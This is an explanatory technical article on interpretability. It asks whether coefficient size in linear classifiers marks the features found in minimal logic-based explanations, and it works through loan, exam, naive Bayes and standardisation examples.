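# Whether large coefficients mark the important features in minimal explanations of linear classifiers

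## Linear classifiers, coefficients and minimal explanations

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes by means of a weighted sum. Each case arrives as a list of numbers, its features. The classifier multiplies every feature by a number of its own, the coefficient (or weight), adds up the products and a constant, and compares the total, the score, with a threshold. With features x_1 to x_n, coefficients w_1 to w_n and constant b, the score is

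s(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n + b

and the class depends on whether s(x) lies above the threshold, which is usually 0. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines both work this way; they differ in how they find the coefficients from training data. Gili (2026), in *From hyperplanes to hyperellipsoids*, a note on teaching the subject, calls linear classification arguably the most widely used machine-learning method in industry, largely because it is simple and easy to interpret.

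Linear classifiers are easy to interpret because anyone can sort the coefficients by size and read off the top features as the important ones. Research on logic-based explanation instead looks for a small set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Such a set may leave out the feature with the largest coefficient and include one with a small coefficient, which raises the question of what coefficient size measures.

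### A loan example

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on four features. It rescales each one to run from 0, the lowest value its form accepts, to 1, the highest. That interval is the feature's range. The bank approves an application when

score = 5 × income + 4 × savings + 2 × time in job − 2 × debt − 2.5

is greater than 0. One applicant looks like this:

| Feature | Coefficient | Applicant's value | Contribution | Worst allowed value | Worst-case loss |
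|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Savings | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Time in job | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Debt | −2 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions add up to 7, the constant brings the score down to 4.5, and the bank approves. The gap, g, is the distance from the score to the threshold, here 4.5. The last column gives the worst-case loss, L_j, the most the gap can shrink when feature j alone moves within its range. The worst value is 0 for the features with positive coefficients and 1 for debt.

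### The common reading of coefficients

Most people who work with such models would say income matters most here because its coefficient is 5. Gili gives the classroom version of this reading, in which a coefficient's sign shows which class the feature pushes towards and its magnitude shows the feature's "absolute importance". Gili adds that the features should first be scaled to between 0 and 1 if some have much larger raw values than others.

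Applied work interprets coefficients the same way. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) averages logistic regression coefficients over several training runs and uses their magnitudes as feature importances to select 23 features. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the absolute value of a feature's coefficient as its importance in credit classification.

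The practice of treating large coefficients as a sign of importance is older than these papers. In *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications*, Setzu, Corbara and colleagues (2023) describe earlier work on guessing a writer's native language, which treated the absolute weight as "proportional to the discriminative power" of a feature. In their example, a classifier that identifies native Spanish speakers writing in English has a high positive weight on "especial", a misspelling of "special" that Spanish speakers tend to produce.

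People have a good reason to judge a feature's importance by its coefficient. In a linear model, if income has a coefficient of 5, raising income by 0.1 raises the score by 0.5 for every applicant, whatever the values of the other features. Few other kinds of model allow such a plain statement. But the coefficient describes the classifier, and an applicant who asks for an explanation is asking about one decision.

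*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) distinguishes two broad kinds of explanation. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its relative importance, while feature selection picks a set of features whose values are enough to determine the prediction. Ranking features by coefficient is a form of attribution, and minimal explanations are a form of selection.

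### Sufficient sets and minimal explanations

A sufficient set is a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision for every combination of allowed values of the other features, including combinations that no real applicant has. The set of all four features is trivially sufficient. A minimal explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A minimum-size explanation is a minimal explanation with the fewest features possible. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026), a paper on linear classifiers that may abstain from deciding, defines both kinds of explanation for features with bounded ranges and notes that a single case can have minimal explanations of different sizes.

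The loan applicant is such a case. With income and savings fixed at their present values, the score is lowest when time in job falls to 0 and debt rises to 1. It is then 4 + 2 + 0 − 2 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the bank still approves, so income and savings form a sufficient set. If savings may also vary, the score can fall to −0.5; if income may vary instead, it can fall to −2.5. Both features are therefore needed, and the set is a minimal explanation. It is also a minimum-size one, because no single feature is sufficient. Even income, which comes closest, falls half a point short.

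If savings, time in job and debt are fixed and income drops to 0, the score is 0 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is enough for approval. Releasing either savings or time in job as well would allow a score of −1.5, and releasing debt would allow −0.5. This set is therefore also irreducible, although it has three features and a different set of two is enough. It also leaves out income, the feature with the largest coefficient.

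The applicant has two more minimal explanations: income with time in job, and income with debt. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the worst-case losses of the features outside it add up to less than the gap.

An irreducible set that is larger than necessary is easy to produce by accident. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) describes a procedure that starts with all the features and tries deleting them one at a time, making each deletion permanent if the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. The result depends on the order in which it tries them. In the loan example, if the procedure tries income first, it deletes income but can then delete nothing else, which leaves the three-feature explanation. If it tries debt first, then time in job, it ends with income and savings. Both are correct minimal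 explanations of the same approval.

For models in general, this procedure needs only one check per feature, while finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many checks. Software that returns "a minimal explanation" may therefore return any of several, and the definition does not rank them.

### Where the names come from

Minimal explanations entered machine learning under several names within about two years. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced them as prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. A prime implicant of a Boolean function, which has true/false inputs and a true/false output, is a set of conditions that suffices to make the function true but no longer suffices if any one of them is dropped. Shih and colleagues converted probabilistic classifiers into decision diagrams with the same input-output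 behaviour and searched those for the explanations.

One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions with four yes/no features: work experience, being a first-time applicant, passing the entrance exam, and a good grade average. An applicant with a "yes" on all four has three PI-explanations:

- work experience and grades
- work experience, first-time application and exam
- first-time application, exam and grades

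This is a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies one probability per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier can be written as a linear one. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) used that step in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* to treat naive Bayes and ordinary linear classifiers together.

The name "abductive explanation" comes from Ignatiev and colleagues. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. In their version, the prediction is the observation, the feature values are the hypotheses, and a logical encoding of the model is the background theory. The method applies to any model that a suitable reasoning program can encode, and they tried it on neural networks. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, treats the prime-implicant and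 abductive approaches as equivalent. The link to classical abduction has since become controversial, as Létoffé and colleagues report while defending it, but the definition does not depend on how that dispute is settled.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" to match the further notions of necessary and complete reasons. Lindner and Möllney had used the term in 2019 in work on moral judgments. Darwiche and Hirth's sufficient reasons are minimal by definition.

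Terminology varies between papers. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use "sufficient reason" for any sufficient set, minimal or not, so a whole input is always a sufficient reason for its own classification. More recent papers tend to use different terms for different grades of explanation. For example, *ExplAIner* (2026), which presents a query language for classifiers, defines weak, plain and minimum abductive explanations.

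| Term | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient set | Weak abductive explanation (Létoffé and colleagues); sufficient reason (Barceló and colleagues) |
| Minimal explanation | PI-explanation (Shih and colleagues); abductive explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); sufficient reason (Darwiche and Hirth) |
| Minimum-size explanation | Cardinality-minimal explanation (Ignatiev and colleagues); minimum abductive explanation (*ExplAIner*) |

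The table omits the "minimum-cardinality explanation" of Shih and colleagues because it is a different kind of explanation. For an admitted student, it consists of the "yes" features that remain after switching as many as possible to "no" without changing the decision. It matches the shortest PI-explanations when the classifier is monotone, meaning a "yes" can never hurt an applicant, but the two can differ otherwise.

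### Four meanings of "important"

Whether income is the most important feature in the loan example depends on what it is supposed to be important for. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls the notion "inherently subjective", though it also reports a consensus that importance should have something to do with predictive power. *Null importance* (2026) separates statistical, predictive, functional and causal relevance, and argues that these can coincide in simple settings but come apart when, for example, features depend on one another or carry the same information. For comparing coefficients with minimal explanations, a slightly different division is more useful:

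- *Being needed to guarantee one decision.* This is what minimal explanations are about, and it comes in degrees. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal explanation of the decision; Darwiche and Hirth call it necessary if it occurs in all of them. In the loan example all four features are relevant and none is necessary. Even income could fall to 0 without changing the outcome, provided the other three stayed put.
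- *Moving the score per unit of change.* The absolute coefficient measures exactly this, by definition. It is the same for every applicant, and it depends on what counts as one unit.
- *Influencing decisions over many inputs.* This depends on who applies as well as on the classifier. If nearly all of the bank's applicants had an income close to 0.8, differences in income would separate few of them, in spite of the 5.
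- *Being related to the true label in the data.* Here the question is whether income has anything to do with repayment. A bank could choose its coefficients by decree. Income would still have the largest one, and nothing would follow about who pays back a loan. The relation may be a mere correlation or a causal one, which *Null importance* treats as separate matters.

These are easy to confuse. *From Heuristics to Analytics* (2026), which forecasts students' effort and progress in online learning, takes the absolute coefficient as "indicating how strongly each feature relates to the target". This treats a fact about the model's score as a fact about the data. The study also removes whole groups of features, retrains the models and measures how much the predictions worsen, which tests more directly whether the features carry information about the target.

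*Adaptive Protection* distinguishes the senses of importance more clearly, comparing three measures for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The first is the absolute value of the coefficient. The second is the average size of the feature's SHAP value, which for a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, so this measure also depends on the spread of the inputs. The third compares the full model with one refitted without the feature.

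Evidence about coefficient size bears differently on each of these four meanings. A proof that some minimal explanation leaves out income concerns the guarantee for one decision. The coefficient can still correctly measure how the score moves with income, and income may still sway most of the bank's decisions. Finding out whether it does requires measuring trained classifiers on many inputs. It is hard to check on ordinary data whether large coefficients pick out the features that determine the label, because nobody knows which features those are. The cleanest tests use data whose true structure the experimenter already knows.

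## What can be proved about leaving a feature out

The loan example assumed that a set of features is sufficient exactly when the worst-case losses of the features outside it add up to less than the gap. A few lines of arithmetic prove this, and a feature's coefficient appears in the proof only as one factor in its loss.

### The omission rule

Take an approved input x and hold some of its features at their present values. The other features are free. Any input z that agrees with x on the fixed features has the score

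s(z) = b + (sum of w_j x_j over the fixed features) + (sum of w_j z_j over the free features)

The fixed features guarantee approval if s(z) is greater than 0 for every allowed z. There are usually infinitely many such inputs, but checking the one with the lowest score is enough, because if that one passes, they all do. Cooper and Marques-Silva (2021) use this reduction in *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* for any classifier that compares a score with a threshold. How hard it is to find the lowest score depends on the classifier.

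For a linear classifier it is easy. Each free feature contributes its own term to the sum and no other feature affects that term, so the lowest total comes from sending every free feature to its own worst value. Moving feature j there lowers the score by L_j. The lowest possible score is therefore

g − (sum of L_j over the free features)

which is greater than 0 exactly when the losses of the free features add up to less than g. If they add up to g or more, the input with all the free features at their worst is a counterexample. It agrees with x on every fixed feature, and the bank turns it down. The argument assumes that the features can all take their worst values at once.

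By the same rule, some minimal explanation leaves out feature j exactly when L_j is less than g. The deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues finds one if feature j is tested first. The result is minimal because, as Cooper and Marques-Silva point out, a feature that cannot be removed when more of the others are fixed also cannot be removed when fewer are. If L_j is at least g, feature j can overturn the decision on its own, so every explanation must contain it.

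In the loan example, income has a loss of 4 and the gap is 4.5, so there must be an explanation without income. If the applicant's debt rises from 0.5 to 1 and nothing else changes, the gap drops to 3.5. This is less than income's loss, so income now belongs to every minimal explanation, even though its coefficient, value and range are the same as before.

### What goes into a loss

For an approved input and a numerical feature that ranges from l_j to u_j, the loss is the absolute coefficient times the distance from the present value to the worse end of the range:

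- L_j = w_j × (x_j − l_j) if the coefficient is positive
- L_j = |w_j| × (u_j − x_j) if the coefficient is negative

A categorical feature takes one of several named values, and the classifier has a separate weight for each. The feature's loss is the weight of the present value minus the lowest of these weights. Suppose the bank also asked about housing and gave 1.5 points to owners, 0.5 to tenants and 0 to people living with their parents. The loss would be 1.5 for an owner, 0.5 for a tenant and 0 for someone living with parents. Marques-Silva and colleagues treat numerical and categorical features together, since the omission rule depends only on the losses.

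Whether a numerical feature can be left out therefore depends on its current value and its range as much as on its coefficient. The resulting loss is compared with a gap that depends on the whole input. If a feature already has the worst value allowed, its loss is zero, however large its coefficient. Such a feature appears in no minimal explanation, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient.

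Suppose an applicant has no income, full marks for savings and time in job, and no debt. The score is 4 + 2 − 2.5 = 3.5, and the bank approves the loan. Savings has a loss of 4, time in job and debt have losses of 2 each, and income has a loss of 0. There are two minimal explanations, savings with time in job and savings with debt. Neither contains income, although it has the largest coefficient of the four features. Leaving income out makes sense because the applicant was approved despite having none, and no other income could have lowered the score.

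For a refusal, the score must not rise above 0, so the worst value of income is now 1. A refused applicant with an income of 0 has an income loss of 5, whereas the approved applicant with the same income had a loss of 0. The bank refuses at a score of exactly 0, so for refusals the combined losses of the free features may equal the gap. A feature's losses in the two directions always add up to its absolute coefficient times the width of its range, and how this total is divided between them depends on the feature's present value.

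### The box and the boundary

The rule also has a geometric form. Each applicant is a point in a box of allowed inputs, which has one dimension per feature and is a rectangle when there are two. The inputs that score exactly 0 form a flat surface called the separating hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. This surface divides the box into an approved part and a refused part.

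Freeing one feature turns the point into a line segment that crosses the box parallel to one of its edges. Freeing two features gives a rectangle, and freeing more gives a slice of the box parallel to one of its faces. If all the fixed values lie at the ends of their ranges, as they always do for yes/no features, the slice is a face. An approval is guaranteed when the slice does not touch the hyperplane.

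Because the surface is flat, if it cuts through a slice, it cuts off at least one corner. A slice with 20 free features has more than a million corners, but only the one with the lowest score needs checking, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one that is.

Along a single axis, the boundary lies at a distance of g divided by |w_j|. A large coefficient therefore does bring the boundary nearer, and to that extent the common reading of coefficients is right. But the range may end before the boundary comes. For the original loan applicant the distances are:

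| Feature | Coefficient | Distance to the boundary | Room before the range ends | Share of the gap used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Savings | 4 | 1.125 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Time in job | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 44% |
| Debt | −2 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 22% |

The last column gives each feature's share of the gap, which is its loss divided by the gap or, equivalently, its room divided by its distance. Features can be free together as long as their shares add up to less than 100%. Income has the nearest boundary of the four, but lowering it to 0 still leaves the applicant a tenth of a unit short of that boundary. For savings, time in job and debt, the boundary is so far away that no applicant with this gap could reach it by changing only one of them, whatever the starting value. Savings has twice the coefficient of time in job, but time in job has twice as far to fall, so their shares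 are equal.

### A counterexample with two features

Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*, give a small case in which the coefficient order fails completely. Their classifier has two features, both with the range 0 to 1, and the score

−0.8 × first feature + 2 × second feature + 0.05

In the paper's example, the classifier puts the input (0.0526, 0.3) in the positive class with a score, and so a gap, of 0.608. The first feature has a negative coefficient, so its worst value is 1 and its loss is 0.8 × 0.9474 = 0.758. The second feature's worst value is 0 and its loss is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The first feature therefore has the larger loss, although someone who looked only at the coefficients would call the second feature decisive.

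Only the second loss is smaller than the gap. If the first feature stays fixed and the second drops to 0, the score is still positive, at 0.008. If the second stays fixed and the first rises to 1, the score is −0.15 and the class changes. The only minimal explanation is therefore the first feature alone, which has the smaller coefficient. The boundary is 0.304 away along the second axis, but the second feature can drop by only 0.3. Along the first axis the boundary is 0.76 away, and the first feature can rise by 0.947, which is enough to cross it.

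The result is correct but narrow, and it is worth seeing how narrow. With the second feature at 0, the score is 0.05 − 0.8 × first feature, which is positive only if the first feature is below 0.0625. The first feature can therefore guarantee the positive class by itself only in a thin strip along one side of the square of inputs. The second feature can do so wherever it exceeds 0.375. Applying the omission rule to the whole square gives the following picture:

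| First feature | Second feature | Minimal explanations | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0625 | At most 0.375 | The first feature alone | 2.3% |
| Below 0.0625 | Above 0.375 | Either feature alone | 3.9% |
| 0.0625 or more | Above 0.375 | The second feature alone | 58.6% |
| 0.0625 or more | At most 0.375 | Both features together | 35.2% |

In more than half of the square, the feature with the larger coefficient is the whole explanation, as the common reading says it should be. In a strip covering about one fortieth of the square, the feature with the smaller coefficient is the whole explanation. This strip exists only because the constant is slightly positive. If the constant were 0 or less, the first feature alone could never guarantee the positive class, and ranking features by their coefficients leaves the constant out.

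Rocha Filho and colleagues use the case to disprove the claim that the second feature is more important for every input, which takes only one counterexample. How often real inputs fall into regions like the strip depends on the data and cannot be determined from the square.

### Finding a smallest explanation

Since a feature's loss decides what it costs to free it, the loss is also the natural quantity to rank features by. Marques-Silva and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

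1. Compute the loss of every feature.
2. Add up all the losses and subtract the gap. The losses of the fixed features must come to more than this amount.
3. Sort the features from the largest loss to the smallest.
4. Fix features in that order until their losses exceed the required amount.

In the loan example the losses are 4, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 9. With a gap of 4.5, the fixed features must account for more than 4.5. Income alone accounts for 4, which is not enough, but income and savings together account for 6, so the algorithm stops with a two-feature explanation. If it had broken the tie between savings and time in job the other way, it would have returned income and time in job.

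The task resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items with different values and sizes to reach a target value with the smallest total size. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every knapsack problem quickly. Here, however, every feature takes up one place in the explanation, so there is never a reason to choose a feature with a smaller loss over one with a larger loss.

Fernandes and Rocha write out the proof that the result has minimum size. Suppose the algorithm stops after k features. Then the k − 1 largest losses were not enough, or it would have stopped earlier. The losses of any other k − 1 features add up to no more than those, so no sufficient set has fewer than k features.

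Computing the losses and picking the features each take one pass, and sorting takes the most time. The total time is log-linear, meaning it grows in proportion to n log n for n features. A million features take on the order of 20 million steps, whereas the number of possible feature sets doubles with every added feature. The earlier decision-diagram method of Shih and colleagues can need exponential time and memory on naive Bayes classifiers.

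The algorithm also implies that the deletion procedure ends with a minimum-size explanation if it tries to delete features in order of loss, smallest first, whereas order of coefficient size doesn't guarantee this. Building an explanation up by coefficient size, largest first, is worse. In the two-feature case, it would start by fixing the second feature, which is not enough, then add the first and return both, although the first alone suffices.

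Largest-loss-first finds a smallest explanation, but other smallest explanations may leave out even the feature with the largest loss. For example, if three features have losses of 4, 3 and 3 and the gap is 5, the losses of the fixed features must add up to more than 5. No single feature is enough, but any two are, so there are three minimum-size explanations, one of which consists of the two features with losses of 3.

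### A naive Bayes example

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a naive Bayes classifier that guesses from four radio stations whether a listener is young or older. It starts from a prior probability of 0.10 for "young" and uses these probabilities of liking each station:

| Station | Young listeners who like it | Older listeners who like it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
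| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In the linear form of the classifier, each answer's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among young listeners to its probability among older ones. A positive weight counts toward "young". The listener in the example likes stations 1 and 3 and dislikes 2 and 4. The classifier predicts "young" with a gap of 2.56.

| Station | Weight if liked | Weight if disliked | Spread | Listener's answer | Loss |
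|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.43 | Likes | 6.43 |
| 2 | −2.95 | 2.95 | 5.90 | Dislikes | 5.90 |
| 3 | −2.83 | 0.40 | 3.23 | Likes | 0.00 |
| 4 | −1.32 | 1.17 | 2.49 | Dislikes | 2.49 |

The spread between the two weights is the absolute coefficient that the station would have if the classifier stored each answer as a single 0 or 1. By that measure station 3 matters more than station 4, but station 3's loss is zero because, of the two answers, liking it already favors "older" more. If the listener had disliked it, its loss would have been 3.23, the third largest. For a yes/no feature, the loss is always either zero or the whole spread.

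The losses add up to 14.82, so the fixed features must account for more than 12.26 of that. Station 1 alone falls well short, but stations 1 and 2 together reach 12.33. The algorithm returns "likes station 1, dislikes station 2". This is the only minimal explanation of the decision, because each of the two losses is larger than the gap.

The classifier's original probabilities confirm that the case is close. If the listener also likes station 4, the product of the prior and the four probabilities is about 0.00036 for "young" and 0.00034 for "older". This small gap keeps station 4 out of the explanation. If the gap were slightly smaller, the explanation would include station 4, but it would still leave out station 3 however small the gap became.

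### More than two classes, and abstaining

When a classifier scores each class separately and picks the one with the highest score, a feature can have a large coefficient in every class and still have no effect on which of two classes scores higher. Gallant (1987) gives an example in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, three decades before the literature on minimal explanations. Gallant's system, MACIE, makes diagnoses from incomplete information. Each input is +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 while unknown, and the system draws a conclusion once the unknown inputs can no longer change it.

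One small case has three possible diagnoses and three inputs, of which only the second is known. On that evidence, the third diagnosis has a score of 4 and the second a score of −3, a lead of 7. The coefficients of the unknown inputs are:

| Unknown input | Coefficient for the second diagnosis | Coefficient for the third diagnosis | Largest change in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 |
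| Third | −5 | −4 | 1 |

The missing inputs can together change the lead by at most 2, so the system rules out the second diagnosis without requesting them. This is the omission rule, with the lead as the gap. The third input has the largest absolute coefficient in both diagnoses, but only the difference between its two coefficients affects the lead, and that difference is small. Against the first diagnosis, where the third input has a coefficient of 5, the difference is 9 and the lead is only 3, so the system does request that input.

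A reject option lets the classifier abstain when the score lies between two thresholds. For an input that the classifier does decide, Fernandes and Rocha still use largest-loss-first but measure the gap from the nearer threshold instead of from 0. To explain an abstention, the fixed features must keep the score from falling below the lower threshold or rising above the upper one. Each free feature therefore has two losses, one downwards and one upwards. A feature's loss may be small in one direction and large in the other, so the features no longer have a single order. Rocha Filho and colleagues find irreducible explanations of abstentions with the deletion procedure, checking each step by linear programming. Fernandes and Rocha find minimum-size ones with an integer program that switches each feature on or off subject to both conditions, and integer programs are hard to solve in general.

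A feature's two losses add up to its absolute coefficient times the width of its range. By the two conditions, the feature can never be free if this product exceeds the width of the band. Wherever the score starts, varying the feature can move it out of the band on one side or the other.

Suppose the bank approves above 1.5, refuses below −1.5 and refers everyone in between to a loan officer. Every feature's range has width 1, so varying income or savings, with coefficients of 5 and 4, can change the score by more than the band's width of 3. Both features therefore belong to every explanation of every referral. Take an applicant with an income of 0.3, savings of 0.25, and 0.5 for both time in job and debt, whose score is exactly 0. Time in job and debt can each move the score by up to 1 in either direction, so either can vary without changing the decision, but not both together. The applicant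 has two minimal explanations, each containing income, savings and one of the other two features. A large enough coefficient thus guarantees that a feature appears in every explanation of an abstention, whatever the feature's value. In an approval, an unfavourable value can make even a feature with a huge coefficient irrelevant.

### The same rule without coefficients

The proof of the omission rule requires only that the score be a sum of separate terms, one per feature, so it also covers generalised additive models. These models apply a separate curve to each feature and add up the results. A curve may be steep in one place and flat in another, so a feature has no single coefficient. It still has a loss, which is the curve's height at the present value minus its lowest height within the range. As in the linear case, the losses of the free features must add up to less than the gap.

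The hard part is now finding the lowest point of each curve. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that finding a smallest sufficient set takes polynomial time if each feature has a limited list of possible values, or if the curves are splines, which are made of joined polynomial pieces. If the features are continuous and each curve is a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the problem is computationally hard.

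Software often doesn't need to compute the exact minimum. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) put upper and lower bounds on each feature's loss and tighten them until the order of the losses is clear. They then search the sorted list for the point at which the fixed features become sufficient. The method relies on an exchange property: replacing a feature in a sufficient set with one from outside it that has a larger loss leaves the set sufficient. They call this loss the feature's "importance", following earlier work by Barceló and colleagues on linear classifiers. It is importance for guaranteeing one decision, and it can differ between inputs.

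The rule fails when features interact, meaning that some term of the sum depends on two or more features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three yes/no features, the middle of which appears in two terms. At the given input, the terms are −2 and 3, so the score is 1. If the middle feature changes, the terms become 3 and −2 and the score is still 1, so the feature can safely be left free. But adding up each term's worst case separately gives a loss of 0 for the first term and 5 for the second, which is more than the gap of 1. This calculation is wrong because it uses one value of the middle feature in the first term and the other value in the second.

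Refaeli and colleagues keep the term-by-term sum as a conservative test of sufficiency. Every set that passes is sufficient, but the test may reject other sufficient sets, so the explanations it leads to may be larger than necessary. Finding a smallest explanation is much harder. They prove that even when each term involves no more than a fixed number of features, this problem is in the worst case as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

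## How units, ranges and dependence between features change the answer

Changing a feature's unit changes its coefficient but not the fitted line. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, cites a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The coefficient of height is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 if in millimetres and 1,549 if in miles.

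### Changing the unit

Suppose a feature has the value x in metres, its range starts at l, and it has a positive coefficient w. In centimetres the value is 100x and the range starts at 100l. To give every input the same score as before, the coefficient must become w/100. The feature's worst-case loss is then

(w / 100) × (100x − 100l) = w × (x − l)

which is the loss it had in metres. Any other positive factor cancels in the same way, and so does the factor for a negative coefficient, where the upper end of the range takes the place of l. The score of the input has not changed either, so the gap is the same. The omission rule uses only the losses and the gap. Every sufficient set therefore stays sufficient, and every minimal explanation stays as it was.

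The loss stays the same when a scale's zero point moves, as from Celsius to Kelvin, because the shift changes only the classifier's constant term. It also stays the same when a scale is reversed, because the coefficient changes sign and the ends of the range swap.

The choice of units can put a classifier's coefficients into any order of size. If the bank in the loan example recorded income from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the coefficient of income would fall from 5 to 0.05, the smallest of the four. Income's loss for the original applicant would still be 4, and the four minimal explanations would be the same. Raw coefficient size therefore cannot determine which features a minimal explanation contains.

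The proof applies to rewriting a finished classifier, but it doesn't cover training a new one on rescaled data. Many training methods penalise large coefficients, and changing a feature's unit changes how heavily its coefficient is penalised.

### A small coefficient on a wide range

Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, predicts exam results in per cent from two features:

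score = 10 + 1.5 × hours of preparation + 5 × mood

Mood ranges from 0 to 5 and preparation from 0 to 50 hours. Mood has the larger coefficient, but it can add at most 25 points, while preparation can add up to 75. Honegger concludes that a larger coefficient would indicate a more important feature only if the data were on a standard scale.

For a single decision, even that is too generous. Suppose the examiners pass everyone who scores above 30, and take two students who pass:

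| Student | Score | Gap | Loss, preparation | Loss, mood | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, mood 3 | 85 | 55 | 60 | 15 | Preparation alone |
| 5 hours, mood 5 | 42.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 25 | Mood alone |

Rescaling both features to run from 0 to 1 would make the coefficients 75 for preparation and 25 for mood. This ranks the features correctly for the first student but not for the second, who hardly prepared, so the preparation value can't fall much.

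### What standardising repairs

The usual way to standardise a feature is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. This multiplies the coefficient by the standard deviation. Changing the unit multiplies the standard deviation by some factor and divides the raw coefficient by the same factor, so the standardised coefficient stays the same. Dividing by the width of the feature's range instead also removes the dependence on units.

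They do not always agree with each other, though. *Alternative Standardizations of Regression Coefficients* (2002) works through a regression in which the two strongest predictors, labelled OUTRATIO and POP, change places according to the measure of spread:

| Coefficient multiplied by | OUTRATIO | POP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.752 | −0.311 |
| Standard deviation | 9.6 | −9.4 |
| Interquartile range (the middle half of the values) | 12.0 | −12.8 |
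| Full range | 44.4 | −42.0 |

For minimal explanations, the full range is the right measure of spread, because the absolute coefficient times the width of the range is the largest loss the feature can have for any input. If this product is smaller than the gap, some minimal explanation leaves the feature out, whatever its present value. If the product is larger, whether such an explanation exists depends on the feature's present value.

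The standard deviation doesn't limit how far the score can fall when a feature is left out of the explanation. A yes/no feature that is "yes" for 10% of people has a standard deviation of 0.3, so standardising shrinks its coefficient to less than a third. Leaving the feature out still lowers the worst-case score by either zero or the whole original coefficient, because the explanation's guarantee has to hold for rare values too. Gelman, who is interested in typical differences between people, sees some merit in the shrinkage because comparing the two extremes of a rare feature could overstate its importance.

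### The dispute over standardised coefficients

Since the 1950s, statisticians have argued about using standardised coefficients to judge which variable matters most across a population. Minimal explanations concern what guarantees a single decision, but several of the statisticians' objections also apply here.

*Interpreting the Results from Multiple Regression and Structural Equation Models* (Grace and Bollen, 2005) gives a short history of the argument over standardised coefficients. The main complaint is that they mix the slope of a relationship with the spread of one particular sample, so two samples with the same slope can give different standardised coefficients if one is more varied. Gelman lists related objections, including King's point in 1986 that changing the range of a predictor changes its rescaled coefficient even if the model stays the same. Bring noted in 1994 that the standard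 deviation describes how a feature varies on its own, whereas its coefficient describes what happens when the other features stay fixed. *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) objected to using either as a measure of effect. Yes/no variables cause further problems, and *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses* (Wurm and Reitan, 2025) quotes a textbook that calls standardising them "nonsense".

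Defenders of standardisation mostly concede these points but argue that it is still useful. Sewall Wright, who had developed path analysis with standardised variables, replied in 1960 that standardisation offers a second way of reading the results, which can deepen understanding. Hargens argued in 1976 that it is appropriate when the theory under test is itself about relative variation. More recently, *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* recommends it for finding the strongest of several candidate predictors.

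Gelman gives the most practical defence of rescaling: people will compare the numbers in a regression table anyway, and the usual alternative is to use whatever units the data came in. In a regression of party identification on data from a 1992 US election survey, the raw coefficient is −0.98 for being black and 0.49 for parents' party. Gelman leaves yes/no features unchanged and divides the others by two standard deviations, so that one unit runs roughly from a low value to a high one. The coefficient for parents' party then becomes 1.66, well above the 0.98 in absolute value for being black.

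This seems a good reason to standardise the coefficients in a table that describes a population. Standardising does not help explain single decisions, because a standardised coefficient is the same for both of the exam students above.

Grace and Bollen propose scaling each variable by its "relevant range", the span of values that the researcher considers likely or of interest. This compromise comes closer to the worst-case loss. They illustrate it with data on plant cover after wildfires in California, partly adjusted for teaching. One unit on their fire severity index changes cover almost 150 times as much as one metre of elevation. Over their relevant ranges, however, severity lowers cover by 19% of cover's relevant range and elevation raises it by 21.9%, which Grace and Bollen call roughly equivalent.

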